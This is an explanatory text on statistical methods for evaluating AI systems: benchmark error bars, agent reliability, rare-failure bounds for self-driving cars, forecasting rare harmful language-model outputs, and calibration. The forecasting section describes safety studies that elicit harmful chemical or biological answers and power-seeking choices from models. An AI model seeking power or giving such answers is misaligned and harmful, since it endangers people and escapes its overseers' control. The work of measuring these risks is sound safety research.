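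The usual standard error formula, applied to each question's average score, suits generalized accuracy. NIST found that it gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes the variation between questions. The mixed models also showed that the GPQA-Diamond question writers' difficulty ratings had little to do with how hard the questions were for language models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on both table reading and judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, their answers to a given question were more consistent from run to run, but their scores varied more from question to question. Extra questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the table task, while extra runs would help more on the argument task.

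### Related questions and paired comparisons

The formulas so far assume that the questions are unrelated. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. In the extreme case, ten questions that always stand or fall together carry as much information as one. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

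SE = (1/n) × √[Σ (sum of (score − average score) within the group)²],

where Σ adds up the results for all groups. If the deviations within a group mostly have the same sign, their sum is large and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary formula.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) |
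|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The clustered standard error for DROP is about three times the ordinary one, so its 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. The adjustment needs a fair number of groups to be reliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals based on the central limit theorem were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals with coverage close to the stated level.

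Comparing two models on the same questions works in the opposite direction and usually makes the result more precise. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 questions right and model B gets 380, a difference of four percentage points. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −1.1 to +9.1 points. But they answered the same set. Both were right on 360 questions and both were wrong on 80, and these 440 reveal nothing about which is better. Model A alone was right on 40, and model B alone on 20. The paired standard error uses the difference d between the two scores on each question:

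SE = √[variance of d / n].

Here it is 1.5 points, and the interval narrows to between +1.0 and +7.0. The same result follows from the two models' separate standard errors and the correlation r between their scores:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

A positive correlation means that the models tend to find the same questions hard, and it makes the standard error smaller.

Accounting for clustering can show that an apparent difference between two models may be due to chance. Miller gives invented scores for two models on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages. One model scores 75.3% and the other 78.0%, and their scores have a correlation of 0.37. The table shows the 95% interval for the first score minus the second.

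| | Separate standard errors | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 questions treated as unrelated | −5.0 to −0.4 | −4.6 to −0.8 |
| Translations grouped by problem | −7.0 to +1.6 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

An analyst who did not group the translations would conclude that the second model was better. With grouping, the interval for the difference between the models includes zero, even after pairing narrows it.

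Comparing many models can also make chance differences look real. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, so if all were equally good, about 12 pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes software that compares every pair and adjusts the results for the number of comparisons, including those an evaluator might prefer not to report. The software also calculates how many questions a comparison needs. By the standard formula for unpaired results, each model must answer about 2,900 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 80% and 77%.

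### What an average hides

Two agents can have the same average success rate and be very different to work with. For example, one might succeed half the time on each of 100 tasks, while the other always succeeds on 50 of them and always fails on the rest.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts | about 3% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | about 97% | 50% |

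Users can learn which tasks to give the steady agent, while with the erratic agent they can try again after a failure. Retrying helps only if the failure is detected, and if the agent issues refunds without supervision, nobody may notice until the money has gone. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same distinction and asks NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends reporting how often a system succeeds in all of *k* attempts, which is shown in the table's second row.

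Real agents lie between the two. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On the rest, its results varied from run to run.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) turns such differences into scores from 0 to 1. Its consistency measures compare repeated runs under the same conditions, while its robustness measures compare normal runs with runs in which something has changed.

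| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)² for each task, averaged, where p is the share of runs that succeed | 4 successes in 5 runs: 0.36 |
| Consistency of action types | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the mix of actions differs between two runs | The same mix every time: 1 |
| Consistency of action order | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's actions into another's, divided by the longer run's length | 3 edits in 10 actions: 0.7 |
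| Resource consistency | exp(−average of standard deviation/mean) for cost, time and similar quantities | Standard deviation half the mean: 0.61 |
| Robustness | Accuracy after a change divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 | A fall from 80% to 72%: 0.9 |

The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. The robustness score averages robustness to three kinds of change: faults such as failed connections, changes in the format of data or tools, and rewordings of the instructions that keep their meaning.

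An agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1 on the outcome measure, so the score means little without the success rate. With few runs, the measure also overstates the consistency of erratic agents. The erratic agent above has a true consistency of 0, but five runs always split unevenly between success and failure, so its expected score is 0.2.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

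Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' stated confidence. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. The agents tended to take similar types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

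Most models handled technical faults and format changes well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The study injected only certain faults, with a fixed probability of 20%, so it does not show that rewording is generally a greater threat than technical failure.

The study used two benchmarks, with one set of controlling software for each. With τ-bench's 26 tasks, even an agent that always gave the same result on a given task would have a 95% interval of about ±18 points around a generalized accuracy of 70%, so small differences between models on that benchmark are weak evidence. The study also set the temperature to zero where possible, which the researchers acknowledge may make agents look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy.

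### How a few long tasks move an estimate

A test with hundreds of tasks can still have too few that bear on a particular estimate. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Despite the size of METR's test suite, the interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, more than a sixfold range.

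METR (2026) describes how it produces such intervals. It fits a curve in which a model's probability of success on a task of length t is

1/[1 + (t/h)^β],

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It then redraws the data at random, with repeats allowed: first the roughly 80 families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It fits the curve again to each new set, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. Redrawing whole families allows for related tasks, much as the clustered standard error does.

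Suppose a model always solves three of the suite's five tasks of 16 hours or more and never solves the other two, and each task comes from a different family. If five tasks are drawn at random with replacement from these five, about 9% of the new sets will contain at most one solved task, and about 8% will contain only solved tasks. A set with almost no solved long tasks lowers the fitted horizon. When every long task in a set is solved, there is too little data to locate the point where the model's success rate falls to 50%, and the fitted horizon can lie beyond the longest task. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so the top of the Mythos Preview interval is an extrapolation. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

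A handful of tasks can change an estimate substantially. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours with the full suite but just over 7 hours without the tasks that METR has made public. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

Easy tasks can distort the estimate too. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few surprising failures on easy tasks had made the original curve slope more gently, which also raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks.

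METR calculates each model's interval separately, so overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally capable. Because the models attempted largely the same tasks, a paired comparison could reveal a clear difference that the separate intervals obscure.

The interval also doesn't include uncertainty about the length of each task. METR measured many lengths by timing skilled people and estimated the rest. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. METR therefore probably overestimated the lengths of some of the tasks listed as longest. One rough correction for this would lower the horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

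## How much testing supports a claim that failures are rare

If a system fails very rarely, a test of ordinary length will probably contain no failures, so any claim about how low the failure rate is has to be based on a perfect score. A score of 50 out of 50 supports only a weak claim, because a system that fails once in 20 uses would still achieve it about 8% of the time.

### The rule of three

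The probability of failure per demand, p, is the chance that a system fails on one use drawn from its real pattern of use. If tests are independent, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, the "rule of three" gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996. The limit is about 6% after 50 tests without a failure and 0.3% after 1,000.

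The same equation gives the number of tests needed for a claimed bound b:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − b).

For a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, that is 29,956 tests without a failure. At 99% confidence it is 46,050.

This is a demanding test even for systems that meet the requirement.

| True failure probability | Chance of 29,956 tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
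| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

Testers can instead allow a few failures. Allowing one raises the number of tests to about 47,400, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000. They have to choose how many failures to allow beforehand, because extending the test after each failure gives a system that fails too often extra chances to pass.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier detects every failure. If its specificity is 80%, it misses a fifth of them, and the number of tests needed without a detected failure rises from 29,956 to 37,445.

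### Test-driving and road deaths

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

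That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. The human rate is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to support a claim that the system's rate is no higher.

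Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. By 2020 the same project, renamed Waymo, had passed 20 million miles, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). That was enough to support a claim about injuries but far short of 275 million miles.

The mileage figures depend on three assumptions. Each mile has to be independent of the others, which is doubtful if a fault causes a string of errors in one storm. The system has to stay the same, but developers keep updating driving software, and strictly speaking each update resets the count to zero. The miles have to match the operational profile, the distribution of roads, weather and traffic that the cars will meet in use.

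A researcher who co-wrote the 2020 paper defends such calculations in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list. The researcher accepts that the assumptions are normally wrong, but recommends checking whether a claim would hold if they were all true, because a claim that fails even then is clearly too optimistic.

### Adding what was known before the test

The rule of three uses only a system's test record. A Bayesian calculation can include earlier evidence, but it needs a prior distribution over every possible failure rate. When the data contain few or no failures, the prior can largely determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only the assessor's prior confidence c that the failure probability is at most some small value ε, usually the engineers' design goal. The method then uses the prior consistent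 with that statement that gives the claim the least support.

Suppose the claim is that the failure probability is no higher than b, where b is larger than ε. The probability c has to lie at or below ε, and it helps the claim least if it all sits at ε, where a run without failures is least likely. The remaining 1 − c can lie anywhere above ε. Any part of it between ε and b would support the claim, so the worst place is just above b, where the claim is false but a run without failures is still as likely as possible. After n tests without a failure, the posterior confidence in the claim is therefore at least

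c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With c = 0.9, ε = 0.00001, b = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.905 and (1 − b)ⁿ is 0.368. The result is 0.814/(0.814 + 0.037), or about 95.7%. If c is 0.5 instead, the result is about 71%.

| Prior confidence c | Confidence after 10,000 tests | Tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95.7% | about 8,300 |
| 0.5 | 71% | about 32,700 |
| 0.1 | 21% | about 57,100 |

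The rule of three requires 29,956 tests for the same bound, so an assessor needs fewer tests than that if their prior confidence is above about 56%, and more if it is below. The assessor's 95% is a posterior probability, whereas the 95% in the rule of three is a confidence level.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. They set ε at one hundredth of human drivers' death rate. An assessor who was 90% confident that the cars met this goal would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they were at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was only 10% confident would need 476 million.

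The lower figure depends mainly on the prior. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim, and 95% means 19 to 1, so the 69 million miles only roughly double the odds. The method also can't support a bound below ε, however long the test, because the assessor hasn't specified how far below ε the failure rate might be. Bounds just above ε require many tests. With c = 0.9, the method needs more tests than the rule of three if b is less than about a third larger than ε.

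Much therefore depends on where c comes from. Zhao and colleagues (2020) base it mainly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as a monitor that can stop the car without using machine learning. The assessor could start with the share of similar systems, verified in the same way, that proved free of dangerous faults over long use. She would lower that figure if she doubted the records and raise it after simulated driving without failures.

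A prior confidence of 90% in the goal Zhao and colleagues use would still be hard to justify from experience. By the rule of three, showing that even one earlier system had met that goal would take about 27 billion miles without a death. Experts therefore have to estimate c from indirect evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend formal procedures for eliciting these judgements. If several values of c are defensible, they advise repeating the calculation with each to see whether the conclusion changes.

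### When tests are correlated

If tests are independent, every success adds some confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a success may not add confidence if the assessor has any doubt about independence. Its model has two unknowns, the overall failure probability and the probability that one failure follows another. If the second is higher than the first, failures come in clusters.

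A simplified version of their calculation shows the effect. The assessor assigns 90% probability to independent failures at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and 9% to independent failures at just over 1 in 10,000. The assessor assigns the last 1% to failures that also occur at just over 1 in 10,000 but with perfectly correlated results, so a run of tests that starts with a success never contains a failure. In practice, such a run could occur because all the tests were unusually easy, or because the program that checked the results missed the failures.

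| Tests without a failure | Confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 95.0% |
| 30,000 | 97.9% |
| 100,000 | 97.1% |
| 300,000 | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

The good system would fail about ten times on average in a million tests, so it would very rarely pass them all, whereas the correlated system almost always would. A long enough run of successes should therefore make the assessor doubt the test.

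The decline depends on placing the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000. If the assessor is 90% sure that the system has no faults, the confidence rises towards 98.9% and doesn't fall. Salako and Zhao consider this assumption reasonable for a nuclear reactor's protection system, which can be simple enough to be free of faults, but not for a self-driving car.

A few failures can lead to more confidence than none. In Salako and Zhao's vehicle example, confidence eventually fell without failures, but approached certainty with some failures among enough successful miles. A failure followed by a success rules out perfect correlation. Consecutive failures required more subsequent testing than isolated ones.

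### Changed software and staged release

Evidence about an old version can support a claim about a new one if the assessor has reason to think the new version is no worse. The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues extends the conservative method to this case by using a joint prior for the failure rates before and after a change. The same approach covers a move to a new environment.

Suppose that, after seeing the test results, the assessor is 95.7% confident that the old version meets the bound and 90% confident that the new version is at least as good. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 4.3% + 10% = 14.3%, so her confidence that the new version meets the bound is at least 85.7%. More testing of the old version could not raise this minimum above 90%, because the 10% doubt about the comparison would remain.

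Developers can gather evidence about a system from its own use by releasing it in stages. They start with a few vehicles or users and expand only if no serious failure occurs. Salako and Muhammad describe a 2022 method called confidence bootstrapping, which uses conservative Bayesian inference to set a lower limit on the chance that the next period of use will be free of failures.

For example, an assessor might give 90% probability to a system having no dangerous faults and make no assumption about the other 10%. The chance of a failure in the first stage could then be as high as 10%. After n uses without a failure, the chance that the next n will also be free of failures is at least 97.4%, whatever the failure rate of a faulty system. If the next stage has only n/10 uses, that chance is at least 99.6%. Most of the risk is in the first stage, so keeping it small limits the harm that a bad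 system can do. Both lower bounds assume that conditions stay the same across stages, which may not be true when a system expands to a new city.

### Records that omit the type of failure

A failure record may be too vague to support a claim, even if the assessor uses it cautiously. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned manoeuvres and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can err by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false pass) or by intervening unnecessarily (a false rejection). The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the total probability of error per decision is below a bound b.

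Before the monitor goes into use, she is 90% confident that the total is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and certain that each type of error has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. While the monitor makes no errors, it doesn't matter whether the log would record an error's type. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a bound just above the goal, and then makes one error. How many more correct decisions would restore her confidence depends on what she knows.

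| What the assessor knows about the errors | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| An error occurred, but its type is unknown | about 10¹⁰ |
| The type is known, and each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10¹³ |
| The type is known, but only the total probability has a minimum | no number is enough |

If false rejections have probability p and false passes have probability q, and the observed error was a false rejection, the chance of seeing it and N successes in a given order is p(1 − p − q)ᴺ. Under the least favourable prior, the good monitor can have a p of only 10⁻¹⁵, which makes the observed error very unlikely. It can also have a q that brings p + q to 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, which makes the long run of successes as unlikely as the prior allows.

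If the type is unknown, only the total t matters, and the chance becomes t(1 − t)ᴺ. A low t makes the error unlikely, while only a high t makes the successes unlikely, so no single value does both. The least favourable prior is therefore less severe, and the assessor regains her confidence about a thousand times sooner because she has less information. The method guarantees the most cautious conclusion only for the evidence it uses.

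The size of the gap depends little on setting the minimum at 10⁻¹⁵. If the minimum were a thousand times higher, the same formula would still require nearly 6 × 10¹² further decisions. Without a minimum for each type, a good monitor might almost never make false rejections, so a single false rejection could destroy the case for it.

When the error types are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest result. For two errors, the possibilities are two false passes, two false rejections, or one of each. This method is conservative, but the result can be zero, so it is better to record the types from the start. Doing so takes some work, because a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. The scenario's numbers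 are illustrative and don't come from a vehicle safety standard.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Suppose a developer tests a language model on 1,000 queries and sees no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or three million dangerous answers in a billion queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a query can have some probability of producing the behaviour even if it did not do so in the test.

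Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other extremes, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. They call this the Gumbel-tail method.

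On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. In the invented example below, the factor is 0.75. The first two rows come from the test, and the others are forecasts.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻³·⁴, or about 1 in 2,400 |
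| 1,000,000 | 10⁻²·⁵, or about 1 in 340 |

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to make each forecast, then compared it with the results for a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Across these settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, it was that close 86% of the time.

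The method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can make a model seem safe to release. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%. The researchers also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose actions such as seeking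 power in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points. A developer most needs a forecast when no prompt in the test has reached 50%, and in those cases the average error rose to 14 points.

The forecasts can fail for several reasons. They rely on only ten scores, so a different sample of queries can change them considerably, and the method gives no margin of error. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, but people trying to misuse a model adapt their queries to its responses. The checks covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extrapolates by a factor of a million.

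Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise the use of fixed sentences and keywords, and instead estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They first asked five small models the same 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When sampled 10,000 times per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

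Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate rare failure rates with fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if the altered model gives harmful answers half the time and each is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's internals.

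Ordinary rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues report that estimates for a set of questions can still predict the average and worst-case risk on new ones. Their estimates depend on a model judge that decides which answers are harmful. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, the measured rate will be about 11 times too high.

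*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model so that the Gumbel-tail method, which is left unchanged, forecasts the model's highest risk scores more accurately. A model whose failures are easier to forecast does not necessarily fail less often.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events in stages, without access to a model's internal workings. If 10% of random prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those prompts produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method generates new prompts by varying those that passed the previous threshold. It worked with as few as 200 model responses, and the researchers applied it to ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and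 Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts are strings of randomly chosen word fragments, not messages from users. Eshra and colleagues state that the probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

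## When a model's own confidence in its answers can be relied on

A failure rate describes a system as a whole, but a user wants to know whether a particular answer is right. A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy on average even if it is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so we need one measure of how well confidence matches accuracy and another of how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

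### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence p, a share p of the answers it gives at that confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured departures from this ideal with the expected calibration error (ECE). The calculation sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

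ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 at 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

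The model is right on 140 of the 200 answers, or 70%. If it stated a confidence of 0.7 every time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. That ability is called discrimination, and the usual measure of it is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The 140 right and 60 wrong answers form 8,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 80 × 40 = 3,200 of them, and 4,000 are ties, so the AUROC is (3,200 + 2,000)/8,400 = 0.62. A constant confidence gives 0.5, the same as guessing.

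The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². This is lowest when c = p, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

| | Original model (0.9 and 0.6) | Always 0.7 | Corrected model (0.8 and 0.6) |
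|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.210 | 0.200 |

If a model is right 70% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.7, its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Stating 0.8 for the half of its answers that are 80% right and 0.6 for the half that are 60% right lowers the score by 0.01. Stating 0.9 instead of 0.8 for the better half raises it by 0.005.

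The choice of bins can distort the ECE in either direction. Wide bins can make it too low because errors in opposite directions cancel. If 50 answers at 0.81 confidence are right 90% of the time and 50 at 0.89 are right 80% of the time, a bin that contains both groups has an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.85, so its gap is zero although each group is off by 0.09. Narrow bins with few answers can make the ECE too high because of chance differences. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 0.8, the share that are right will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average. With 1,000 answers, the average difference falls to about 0.01. The ECE uses absolute values, so these chance gaps don't cancel across bins.

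### Recalibration by temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their time were more accurate than older ones but often worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an ECE of 4.9%, while a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% and was clearly overconfident. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss (the error measure that training minimises) by raising the network's confidence. In one run, this late stage cut the test error from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse.

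Temperature scaling, a remedy for miscalibrated confidence, divides all the network's scores by a single number T before converting them into probabilities. For a classifier with two labels whose scores differ by 3, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%. With T = 2, the difference shrinks to 1.5 and the confidence falls to 82%. Engineers choose the T that makes the correct labels in a held-out set most probable. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

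Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters fitted the held-out set too closely and raised the ECE to 25.5%. On one set of news articles, where the ECE was already below 1%, temperature scaling increased it slightly.

A single temperature T can only raise or lower a model's confidence on all inputs together, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident on some kinds of input and underconfident on others. The correction may also fail when the inputs change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse on changed data.

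### Answering only when confident

In selective answering, a system uses its confidence to decide which questions to answer and which to pass to a person. In the following invented test, a model answers 1,000 questions at four levels of confidence.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Share answered | Wrong answers accepted | Error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 12 | 3.0% |
| 0.85 | 70% | 42 | 6.0% |
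| 0.70 | 90% | 102 | 11.3% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 152 | 15.2% |

Plotting the last column against the second gives the risk–coverage curve. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at about 15.2%. The average error along the curve is called AURC, and lower values are better.

The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs $50, and passing a question to a person costs $10 and always produces the right answer. The total costs for the four thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.50, are $6,600, $5,100, $6,100 and $7,600, so 0.85 is best. Accepting only answers whose chance of being wrong is below 10/50, or 20%, gives the same result, because the answers at 0.85 were wrong 10% of the time and those at 0.70 were wrong 30% of the time.

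If at most 5% of accepted answers could be wrong, only the 0.95 threshold would remain an option. At that threshold, 12 errors in 400 answers give a 95% interval of 1.7% to 5.2% for the error rate. The upper end is above 5%, so the test doesn't quite show that the threshold meets the requirement. Choosing the threshold and measuring its error on the same questions also tends to make the error look lower than it is, so engineers should check the threshold on new questions.

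Finding a threshold this way doesn't require calibration, because the curve depends only on the order of the confidences. Calibration matters to users who have no labelled test set of their own and must treat a stated confidence of 0.85 as an 85% chance that the answer is correct.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, split conformal prediction. For example, it could be applied to a road-sign classifier with 99 labelled images kept out of training and an error allowance of 10%.

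1. For each held-out image, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The general rule for n images and an error allowance α is to take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the cut-off is 0.85.
3. For a new image, include every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off, which here means every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier gives "stop" 0.60, "yield" 0.25, "no entry" 0.10 and all other signs 0.05 together, the set is "stop" and "yield".

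The guarantee requires the 99 held-out images and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition. The standard proof, which *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) restates, starts by adding the new image's score for its correct label to the 99 held-out scores. Because the images are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, assuming no ties. The set includes the correct label exactly when the new score doesn't exceed the 90th smallest held-out score. This happens when at most 89 held-out scores lie below it, which means its rank is 90 or lower. The probability that the set contains the correct label is therefore 90%, and ties can only raise it.

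The proof doesn't depend on how good the classifier is, so a poor one still achieves 90% coverage, but with sets too large to be useful. The method also needs a minimum number of images. With only eight, step 2 requires the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every label.

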